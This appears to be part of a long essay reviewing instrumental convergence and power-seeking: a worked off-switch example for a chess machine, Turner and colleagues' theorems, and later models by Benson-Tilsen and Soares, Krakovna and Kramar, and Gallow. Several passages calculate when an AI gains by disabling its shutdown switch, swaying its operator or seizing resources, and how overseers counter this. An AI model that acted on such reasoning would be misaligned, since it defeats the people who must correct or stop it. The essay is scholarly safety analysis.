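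In a comment on *Chess bots do not have goals*, a MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* argued that chess systems are safe because they aren't very general, not because they lack goals. The commenter meant that these systems have a very small action space, so people can list every possible output and check that none is dangerous. This is a good reason to trust a chess engine, but it concerns the available actions rather than the system's breadth. What the actions affect also matters more than how many there are. AlphaZero's shogi version has 11,259 possible moves, more than twice as many as the chess version, and none of them affects anything beyond the shogi board.

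Something like instrumental convergence appears within chess. The version of Stockfish that played AlphaZero scored positions partly by the value of the pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. These help with many ways of winning, though none is itself a win. Programmers chose these features, so they are weak evidence about what a planner would discover for itself. But they suggest that a planner limited to chess has uses for resources and survival when these are things on the board.

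### A machine that can give up a game

An example shows how the world model, the planning horizon and competence outside the task combine. A machine is due to play a match of H games, and its goal is to win as many as possible. It has a 0.6 chance of winning each game it plays. After the first game, there is a 0.3 chance that its operator will switch it off for the rest of the match. The machine can give up the first game and use the time to try to disable the switch, and it succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the chance of shutdown stays at 0.3.

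Suppose first that the switch is missing from the machine's model. The machine then predicts that it will win 0.6 × H games, or 6 in a ten-game match. The true average is only 4.38, because the operator may switch the machine off. The machine never considers disabling the switch, and it would count giving up a game as a pure loss.

Now add the switch to the model and the attempt to the action set. If the machine plays normally, it expects 0.6 wins from the first game. It has a 0.7 chance of staying on for the other H − 1 games, so its expected total is:

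0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 × (H − 1)

If it goes for the switch instead, it wins nothing in the first game. It will still be on afterwards if the attempt works, or if the attempt fails and the operator leaves it running anyway. The chance of this is q + 0.7 × (1 − q), or 0.7 + 0.3q, so its expected total is:

(0.7 + 0.3q) × 0.6 × (H − 1)

The attempt therefore costs 0.6 wins and gains 0.3q × 0.6 × (H − 1). It is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the cost, which simplifies to:

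q × (H − 1) > 10/3

If the attempt is certain to work (q = 1), it raises the machine's average number of wins in matches of five games or more. In a four-game match, the machine would average 1.86 wins by playing normally and 1.8 by disabling the switch. In a five-game match, the averages are 2.28 and 2.4. In a ten-game match, the attempt raises the average if q is above about 0.37. At q = 0.5, for instance, the average rises from 4.38 wins to 4.59.

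The condition doesn't depend on how well the machine plays chess. A better player gives up more by skipping the first game but gains more from staying on, and the two effects cancel exactly, so a machine that wins 99% of its games faces the same choice as one that wins 10%. This helps explain why making a chess engine stronger doesn't bring it any closer to resisting shutdown.

The scope of the model determines whether the machine considers the switch, and the horizon determines whether protecting future games is worth losing one now. Competence outside chess affects the choice only by changing q. But the machine acts on its own estimate of q, so if it greatly overestimates its chances, it may try to disable the switch and fail.

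### How much competence the attempt needs

In this example, even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile if the match is long enough. With q = 0.01, the match must have at least 335 games. This holds only if failure has no consequences beyond the lost game.

Suppose instead that the operator notices every failed attempt and switches the machine off for the rest of the match. The machine then plays on only if the attempt works, and the attempt is worthwhile only when q exceeds 0.7 + 1/(H − 1). The table shows how high q must be in each case.

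| Games in the match | If failure has no further consequences | If failure leads to certain shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 5 | Above 0.83 | Above 0.95 |
| 10 | Above 0.37 | Above 0.81 |
| 50 | Above 0.07 | Above 0.72 |
| 100 | Above 0.03 | Above 0.71 |

If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, an attempt with less than a 0.7 chance of success is not worthwhile, however long the match, because the machine already has a 0.7 chance of staying on if it does nothing. A long horizon can make up for low competence when failure has minor consequences, but only to a limited extent when the consequences are severe.

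How broad the machine's competence must be to reach a given q depends on what protects the switch. If the switch is a setting in a file the machine can edit, it may only need to predict what one command does. The data-centre program could perhaps move its own server to the bottom of its maintenance list, using skills it already has. If the operator keeps the switch in a locked room, the machine might have to persuade someone to open the door, which would require some knowledge of people and the ability to communicate with them. Broader competence also gives the machine more routes to choose from, so it is more likely to find one with a high q.

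Some very ambitious projects might not need breadth either. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes his view that strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to take over much of the accessible universe. But Bostrom assumes the agent is patient, takes care to avoid existential risks, and has no opponents. An operator who guards the switch is an opponent, and could make q very low for an agent that would do well if left alone.

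### Bostrom on search that leaves the task

In chapter 10 of the same book, Bostrom describes how search could lead to actions outside a task. He discusses a proposal to build superintelligence as a tool, more like ordinary software than an agent. In the extreme case, a programmer would state a formal criterion of success and leave a powerful search process to find a solution that meets it.

One danger is that the solution meets the criterion in a way nobody intended and does harm when someone carries it out. Bostrom thinks trouble could also arise while the search is still running. A sophisticated program might plan its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. Its plan could then start with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it.

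The program's goal could be as narrow as answering one question, and it would still have reasons to act in the outside world. This is because it plans its own computation, which depends on hardware and on people not interrupting it. AlphaZero manages its search only by concentrating its simulations on promising moves. Its developers set the limit at 800 simulations per move in training and one minute per move in the match against Stockfish, and AlphaZero has no action that would raise it.

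Bostrom writes that software can find such plans once its cognitive abilities reach a high enough level. Chess engines overtook the best humans decades ago, but their growing ability has only let them look further ahead in the game, not consider anything outside it. This suggests that Bostrom's claim needs qualifying, because whether a program can find such plans depends on whether its abilities include modelling its hardware and operators.

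According to Bostrom, a machine would probably need a world model at least as rich and realistic as a normal adult's to have a chance of even thinking of a workable plan to take over the world, although extra skill in some areas might compensate for ignorance in others. The plan might require inventing a weapon generations ahead of its time or running a propaganda campaign that no human could match. For a program whose only goal is to keep its search running for another hour, the world model might need to include only which process is about to stop it and how to delay that process.

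### Restricting the model or the actions

*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* argues that designers will usually want narrow models because modelling the whole world is wasteful. An AI that runs a company has little need to model the physics of desk chairs, and thinking about how to get around its off switch would distract it from its job. But when shutdown interferes with the job, thinking about the switch can improve performance. In the ten-game match, a machine that ignores the switch averages 4.38 wins, while one that can reliably disable it averages 5.4.

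Designers may also need to include shutdown in the model so that the program can do its task. The data-centre program, for example, can't plan maintenance without predicting which servers will be off, and its own server may be one of them. Its designers could leave the switch in the model and remove every action that operates it, but ordinary actions can affect the operator too.

Suppose the match machine can make only chess moves, but its model includes the fact that its operator is more likely to leave it on after an exciting game. Playing the first game for excitement lowers its chance of winning that game from 0.6 to 0.4, but also lowers the chance of shutdown afterward from 0.3 to 0.2. If there is no later risk of shutdown and it plays any remaining games normally, its average over a ten-game match rises from 4.38 wins to 4.72. It would be protecting itself using only legal chess moves.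 Programs that recommend videos or articles raise a similar concern, because their recommendations can change the people who use them.

A search can also exploit things its designers never represented. Bostrom describes an experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best. Its task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The algorithm turned its circuit board into a makeshift radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby personal computers. It had no model of radios or computers, but it tested its designs on physical hardware, so anything in the laboratory that affected the circuit could affect the score. AlphaZero tests its moves in a simulation that contains only the rules of chess, which makes the restriction much more reliable.

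Even a chess program runs on a real computer, though. Over many games, it could learn to search in a way that uses up the computer's memory. If the operating system then closed other programs to free some, the chess program could search more thoroughly, and training would reinforce the habit. The program would have taken resources from other software without representing that software. This case is hypothetical and depends on details of the program and the operating system, and a memory limit would probably prevent it.

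*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* also recommends checks outside the planner. Simple checks are already common, such as programs that turn themselves off if they lose contact with a central computer for a few seconds. A more ambitious design would train one AI to operate a robot and another to veto any action that disables the robot's off switch. A commenter objected that the overseer would need to predict the effects of actions at least as well as the AI it was checking. For example, the robot might leave its switch intact but walk into a metal enclosure that blocks the signal. The author replied that even an overseer less intelligent than a human would be valuable, because it could check every action in real time.

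In the match example, an overseer lowers q. If the overseer only blocks attempts, a failed attempt loses the machine just the first game, so in a fifty-game match q has to stay below about 0.07 for an attempt not to be worthwhile. If the operator shuts the machine down after any failed attempt, keeping q below 0.7 is enough, however long the match.

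## The theorem of Turner and colleagues and the agents it describes

The match machine has a single goal, and a long enough match gives it a reason to go for the switch. But instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, and a sceptic can answer any example with another goal for which the claim fails. In a public debate in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador guessed that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost none of the scenarios an AI might face. Alexander Turner quotes him in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of research that tries to replace such guesses with a count.

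Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the formal version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, among all the goals an agent could have, those that favour giving up options never outnumber those that favour keeping them open. The proof doesn't depend on how many domains the agent has mastered, but it does assume that the agent always makes the best possible choice, which is a much bigger assumption in some environments than in others.

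### States, policies and values

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of choice over time. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. In Pac-Man, the state is everything on the screen and the actions are the directions the player can move. The theorem covers processes with a finite number of states and assumes that the agent can see the whole state.

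A reward function assigns a number to every state and serves as the agent's goal. The agent adds up its rewards over time, and the discount factor γ shrinks the later ones, as it did for the chess robot's wins. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher discounted total, and that total is the optimal value of the starting state.

A machine with six possible states is enough to show how the theorem works. From its starting state, the machine can go to "off", where it stays for ever, or to a hub. From the hub, it must move to one of three permanent states, A, B or C. Each state has a random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The machine knows its rewards, but someone trying to predict its behaviour does not.

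### A formula for power

Turner and his co-authors treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E stands for the average over reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total future reward into a reward per step. For example, if every state gave a reward of 1, the future rewards would add up to 99 with γ at 0.99, and the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. Multiplying by the fraction gives 1 for any γ between 0 and 1.

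At "off", the machine gets the same random reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of a random number between 0 and 1. At the hub, it can pick the best of three such numbers. The best of n numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the hub's power is 3/4. Neither figure depends on γ, because at the hub the machine makes its choice at the next step.

The horizon affects power when the options are further away. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two permanent states now with a choice between three after a one-step wait. The immediate choice has a power of 2/3 and the delayed one 1/2 + γ/4, which is greater only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a domestic example in which one flatmate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses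 where they will both live next year. Which of them has more power depends on how much next year matters.

### What "most" means

These figures rely on the assumption that rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The main results of the 2021 paper don't need it, because they use a different way of counting.

The values of any reward function can be reassigned to the states in every possible order, and each order gives a reward function. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting values, at least as many of these orders support it as go against it. Orders that favour neither side don't count.

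Suppose that γ is so close to 1 that only the machine's final state matters, and that the rewards are 0.9 for "off", 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. The machine then does best by ending in "off". But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four states give 0.9 to "off". Under the other 18, it does best by going to the hub. Any four different numbers would give the same split.

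With "most" defined in this way, Turner and colleagues prove two main results:

- States with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions.
- An action that leads to more options is optimal for most reward functions, when compared with one that leads to fewer.

The results depend on a strict definition of "more options". In the paper, a possible future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. One state has at least as many options as another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future of the second state into a future of the first. The result about actions also requires that the agent has no other route to the states in question.

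The six-state machine doesn't quite meet this condition. Its futures include "off, off, off" and "hub, A, A". Renaming states can't make these match, because the first stays in one state throughout while the second changes state after the first step. But if the machine has to pass through a "powering down" state on its way to "off", the futures become "powering down, off, off" and "hub, A, A". They match once "powering down" swaps names with the hub and "off" swaps names with A. The futures that end in B and C are left over, so the hub offers strictly more futures.

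The same swap explains why the theorem is true. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0.5 for powering down, 0.9 for "off", 0.6 for the hub, and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Per step, shutting down is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.86. The best alternative, going through the hub to B, is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.69, so the machine shuts down. If the reward for powering down is swapped with the hub's, and the reward for "off" with A's, shutting down is worth 0.33 and going through the hub to A is worth 0.86.

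This works for any numbers. Whenever a reward function favours shutdown, the swap turns it into one that favours the hub, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So at least as many reward functions favour the hub as favour shutdown.

Few environments have such an exact symmetry. To cover more of them, the paper also considers agents that maximize their average reward per step, with γ equal to 1. Only the states the agent keeps visiting in the long run then matter, so an extra step at the beginning of one path makes no difference. This case includes the original six-state machine, because "off for ever" matches "A for ever" whatever came before.

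The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the orders support the claim, though in the six-state machine more than half do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee to three-quarters for shutdown avoidance in the 2021 paper's toy environment.

An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In one environment in the 2021 paper, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For most reward functions, going north for the extra options is a detour. The paper's results therefore apply most directly to choices where each action leads to states that the other doesn't.

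### The effect of the horizon

At the start, the six-state machine compares the reward for "off" with the value of going through the hub. Per step, the hub route is worth (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best reward among A, B and C. That figure is always between 0 and 1, and the reward for "off" is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, so the chance that the hub route is better equals its average value:

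(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

When γ is close to 0, the machine looks only one step ahead. It compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the hub, and each is equally likely to be higher. The chance that avoiding "off" is optimal rises to 0.625 when γ is 0.5 and 0.725 when γ is 0.9, and approaches 0.75 as γ approaches 1.

The hub has more power than "off" at all of these discount factors. A very short-sighted machine could therefore give up a lot of power without making a mistake, because the extra options would be worth almost nothing to it by the time it could use them.

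Suppose instead that the machine could go straight from the start to A, B or C. "Off" would then be its best choice in only a quarter of cases, however short the machine's horizon. But this wouldn't be instrumental convergence, because the machine would be going directly to the state with the most reward, whereas it may get very little reward at the hub and goes there to reach the states that come after it.

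Turner's 2019 paper makes this connection exact for rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. It defines instrumental convergence as one action being more likely than another to be optimal. It proves that instrumental convergence occurs somewhere beyond a given state only if at least one possible future's chance of being optimal changes with γ. If a longer horizon never changes what is best for any goal, the environment has no instrumental convergence. In the paper's terms, the agent must sometimes face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

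The result doesn't set a minimum horizon. The three-quarters figure applies to a machine that has to look two steps ahead. If the hub were at the end of a corridor of a thousand states, a discount factor of 0.9 would make A, B and C almost worthless as valued from the start, and the machine would need a factor much closer to 1.

### Pac-Man and the off switch

Turner and colleagues give an example from Pac-Man in which a ghost is waiting on the player's left. If the player moves left, it dies and enters a "game over" state that it can never leave. If it moves right, it stays alive and can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. They keep the rules of the game but drop the usual score, so the goal could be any that can be expressed as a reward for particular screens. When γ equals 1, most reward functions favour going right.

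Few of these reward functions have anything to do with winning at Pac-Man. One might reward the agent for sitting in the top corner for ever, and another for going back and forth between two corridors, and the agent would have to stay alive to do either. Some reward functions do make it best to die immediately, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps only one in a million does.

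The paper also treats shutdown as a terminal state that leads only back to itself. This is a stronger condition than being a state the agent can stay in. A robot could stand in the middle of a room forever, and for most reward functions it would be better off ending up somewhere else, but it might still cross the middle of the room to get there. It can't pass through shutdown, so if its best long-run outcome is anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown completely.

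The count depends on "off" being one state. Suppose the six-state machine could choose among nine versions of "off", perhaps because the screen can freeze in nine colours, each with its own reward. With γ close to 1, the best of the twelve permanent states would be a version of "off" in three-quarters of cases, so most reward functions would favour shutdown.

Turner discusses this problem in *MDPs are not subjective*. Turner concedes that if "game over" were really an enormous number of different states, optimal policies would tend to die at once. The post also describes a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal power.

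The post's answer is that nobody can choose the state graph after the fact. The designers decide what the agent observes and can do, the game or the world determines what happens next, and together these fix the graph. Whether Pac-Man has one "game over" state or many is therefore a factual question about a particular agent.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theorem's predictions depend heavily on the scope and detail of what the agent observes. An AI whose state covers a whole building could distinguish many futures in which it is off, such as one with the lights on and one with the building empty. It couldn't move between them after shutdown, but it might be able to choose one beforehand. Whether shutdown still offers fewer futures than staying on depends on how many such futures there are and what else the AI could do.

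### The agent in the theorem

The theorem applies to a machine with six states, so it can't depend on breadth. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* also uses noughts and crosses as an example. An agent plays against an opponent with fixed replies and gets a random reward for each final board. In one position, every move but one ends the game, and the other move leaves five more endings within reach. With a long horizon, that move is optimal for half of all goals, and each of the others is optimal for only a tenth. An agent that always chose correctly here would tend to keep its options open, even if it could do nothing but play noughts and crosses.

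The theorem doesn't require planning either. "Optimal" describes what a policy does, however the system arrived at it. A table with one row for each state would be an optimal policy for the six-state machine if its entries happened to be right. The horizon is part of the standard for judging the policy, and the system that follows the policy may never look ahead. This fits the argument that trial and error could teach a system to protect its switch without any explicit plan.

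The theorem assumes perfect choice instead of planning. For a given reward function, this means that the agent acts as if it knew exactly how its environment works. This is a very weak assumption in a world of six states, but an appendix to the 2021 paper shows how much it can matter in a larger world.

The environment in the appendix has only a few states, but its number of actions has about ten billion digits. Half of the actions at the start take the agent left and half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent can therefore choose among three final states on the right and two on the left. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third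 and fourth states. It finds just one outcome on the right, so it has more control on the left. With uniformly distributed rewards, the right has a power of 3/4 for the optimal agent and 1/2 for the learner, while the left has a power of 2/3 for both.

Turner and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's power by the policies it can actually find. On that measure, learning is a way of gaining power. The measure also brings back the question of competence, because a system has to know enough about its surroundings to find the action that keeps its options open. The theorem doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough.

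A system's instrumental goals also depend on its available actions, and giving it more abilities can remove an instrumental goal as well as add one. Driving to the nearest airport is usually a good start for someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as quickly as possible. But as Turner notes in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, this is not true for someone with a private jet that can take off from anywhere. That person has more power than the driver but less reason to go to the airport.

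Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks usually can't see everything that matters. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some orderings of the rewards are more likely than others in practice. In a note added in May 2023, Turner is much harsher about the informal account. He calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, but he stands by the technical claims.

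### From staying on to taking resources

In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to "seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of any other agents in the environment. This claim goes well beyond shutdown, and Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for it. Turner and colleagues don't present it as a theorem, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

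The theorem lacks a concept of a resource. In a review published with *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth explains that this is because a Markov decision process of this kind treats the state of the whole world as a single object without parts. This makes it hard to say that an agent controls one part of the world and not another, or that two agents want the same thing. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

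The conjecture follows only if the state graph contains much more than an off switch. Suppose the data-centre program can keep using its own server, which gives it access to two permanent states, or take a server from another department, which gives it access to six different ones. The rewards of all eight states are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. As γ approaches 1, the probability that taking the server is optimal approaches 6/8, or 0.75.

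This graph includes the other department's server, an action that takes it, and the assumption that people do nothing in response. If the department always notices and switches the program off for good, taking the server leads to a single permanent state instead of six, and the chance falls to 1/3. If the department notices half the time, the chance is about 0.49, so there is no longer a tendency to take the server.

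Even in the first case, the department suffers only if it needed the server. If the program could get the same server by asking for it, stealing would give it no more options than asking. The theorem is about how many futures an agent can reach. Whether reaching them harms anyone depends on who else needs the resources and how scarce they are, which are facts about the real world that don't follow from the theorem.

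Wentworth suggests where a general argument might come from. In a real-time strategy game, players constantly create and destroy units and buildings. Over long periods, mostly just a few totals matter, such as how much of each resource a player has, because everything else takes resources to build or replace. Agents that want to affect the distant future for very different reasons would then compete for the same few things. This claim is about the environment, and it could be true of the real world whether or not any general intelligence lives there.

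The argument here depends on how open-ended the environment is. In the data-centre graph, the program can gain at most the spare servers in the building. The argument extends to taking resources from everyone only if, in the graph, gaining more resources keeps making more futures reachable, and those resources include the ones people depend on. Money works this way in a human economy, but Turner observes that it would be useless to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

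The assumption of perfect choice becomes much more demanding in such an environment. An optimal policy for the data-centre graph only has to get a handful of decisions about servers right, but one for a graph that includes markets, governments and human opponents would have to act competently in all of those domains. Optimality in that larger graph therefore requires breadth, even though breadth does not appear in the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether a system that understood only part of that world would start gathering resources within the part it understood. The data-centre case suggests that it could, if that part included something worth taking and a good enough chance of getting away with it.

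In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) makes a bolder claim about the real world. He predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world because, he argues, most goals would conflict with human ones and resources are limited. To argue that an AI could succeed, he cites abilities that the theorem doesn't need, including general-purpose intelligence, reasoning much faster than a human brain, and copies running on thousands of computers. He also argues that people couldn't just switch such an AI off, because an AI smarter than any human would have anticipated the attempt.

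The thesis also describes how people could lose control without any general agent. Thousands of narrow systems, each built to capture people's attention or money as social media platforms do, compete for these resources until nobody can easily remove the systems. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. To capture attention or money, even a narrow system would need some model of its users, if only of what keeps them watching.

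## Later theorems and the philosophical objections to them

The 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues does not represent resources, but a model from 2016 does. Other researchers have since tried to relax the theorem's assumption that the agent chooses perfectly, and to replace its random goals with goals that training might produce. Each of these results relies on its own assumptions about the environment, how far ahead the agent looks, and what the agent can do.

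### Agents that divide resources between regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe made of separate regions. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Its options in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent stops after a finite number of steps, and its score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

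Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions. If it can extract resources there without using up more than it gains, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. Another theorem covers agents that do care about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by 5 points of utility, and the extra resources would bring more than 5 points elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes them.

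Their example, a universe of bits, works even at a very small scale. People might live in a region with the bits 1001, while the agent cares only about a second region, which starts as 0000 and scores a point for every 1. The agent can burn any bit for a unit of energy, which it can spend to turn a 0 into a 1. Using only its own region, it could burn two bits and flip the other two, scoring 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it scores 4. Making the agent care about 1s in the people's region doesn't protect the pattern 1001 either, because the agent then turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

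Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to trade with humans or leave them alone. In the model, the agent trades only if trading brings in more resources than force would, and it leaves people alone only if taking their resources would use up more than it gains. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect people, because the agent can take those as well.

The agent in the bit universe needs only two skills, burning and flipping, so the theorems don't require breadth. They do assume that the agent knows exactly how every region will respond to every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that in a realistic environment this amounts to assuming the agent is more or less omniscient, and that their model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The agent is also outside its universe, so nothing can damage it unless someone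 adds a special rule. The model therefore supports resource acquisition better than self-preservation, whereas the 2021 theorem does the opposite.

### Agents that don't choose perfectly

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a list of rewards, into a decision. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it picks something from the first set, rearranging the setting in a certain way makes it pick from the second.

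Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 respectively. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome chooses death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the agent choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to death and four to survival. In general, if n different rearrangements of the values each move the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, then at least n times as many ways to assign the values lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

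The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. In one example, it reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. In another, it picks an outcome at random, so it survives two-thirds of the time. Both count as tending towards survival under the definition, but neither treats survival as a means to something else. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

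The horizon matters because an agent can be retargetable over its next action or over its long-run results. Suppose a player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If it makes the move with the highest immediate reward, and the five rewards all differ, it climbs down under only a fifth of the possible orderings of those rewards. If it chooses by where it will be a thousand steps later, it climbs down under most orderings, because almost everything it could reach by then requires it to be alive.

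Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so it would never discover a reward for a sword in another room, however large. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games like this one, explores much further, so changing the rewards can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general. In 2022, they thought reinforcement learning agents didn't resist shutdown because the agents couldn't learn the complicated actions required.

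This answers part of the question that the 2021 theorem left open. An agent must be competent enough to reach the outcomes that staying alive makes possible, but those outcomes can all be in one video game. The flexibility in the theorem is a property of the training method, which can produce agents with many different goals. Each of those agents may be very narrow. AlphaZero's training method, for example, produced separate programs for chess, Go and shogi.

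### A trained agent in a new situation

Developers don't choose goals at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, drawn at random from all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

Many goals can pass this test. Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

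Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. From there it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Training therefore puts no limits on the rewards of the states the agent can now reach, so Krakovna and Kramar can swap those rewards and the goal will still be consistent with training.

In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and a charging dock is worth 4 per step. The agent can reach the dock one step later than it could shut down, and can then stay there forever. With a discount factor of 2/3, staying at the dock is worth twice its per-step reward, or 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 4 and staying at the dock is worth 20, so the agent stays on. For this dock, the argument works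 with any discount factor above 0.5. If the agent could reach the dock only at the tenth step and return every ten steps after that, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.93.

If n states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. That is at least three-quarters of the goals with three such states, and at least 99% with 99. A longer horizon can raise this fraction because more distant states can then count.

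The result depends partly on how the model treats shutdown. A reward that continued after shutdown would make shutdown much more attractive. The model also excludes negative rewards, so staying on never lowers the agent's total reward. An agent that lost a point for every step until it finished might prefer to be shut down.

The random draw is the weakest assumption. A goal compatible with CoinRun training could reward anything in states the agent has never visited, even standing next to the third obstacle. But the agent actually learned to run to the end of the level, where it had always been rewarded in training. If training favours simple goals like this, the proportion of compatible goals that favour staying on may be a poor guide to the goal an agent will learn.

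The theorem also assumes that the agent still acts optimally after it has left every familiar state. This comes closer to requiring generality than anything in the other two models. The agent's skill has to carry over to new situations, though it doesn't need to be good at many things. The CoinRun agent could still run and jump when the coin had moved, while a chess program connected to a warehouse robot would probably do nothing useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies the less extreme case of an agent that is safe in one setting and moves to a similar one.

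### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants that an AI might have random desires, then uses decision theory to ask which choices those desires would make rational. They assign an independent value to each way the world could turn out, so knowing one value doesn't help predict the others. Each outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about, so an agent that loves calculating digits of π can dislike taking a break to gather resources, even if it would end up with more digits.

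Under these assumptions, any two options are equally likely to be the better one, even when the options are survival and death. But when there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to another, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards leaving less to chance. An uncertain option is worth an average of several random values, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed outcome or either of two coin flips between other outcomes. If the outcomes' values all come from the same normal distribution, the guaranteed outcome is best about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%.

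The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them leads to the better of two others. If the values of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes that rationality requires an agent to keep its desires. It argues that an agent which abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to pursue a goal it has. But Gallow's agent chooses while it still has the old desires, and they can count against the change.

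The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If an agent can have only one prize, and can either take today's or wait for one of four others, it waits in four-fifths of cases. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve at least one round of roulette, so, other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

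The biases can also pull in opposite directions. Gathering power may give an agent more choices while leaving more to chance, and in a discussion of the paper Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think an agent with random desires is more likely than not to promote its own survival, improve its mind or acquire resources. *The Veto Variable*, whose own argument relies on instrumental convergence, concedes that Gallow's analysis doesn't produce a bias towards self-preservation.

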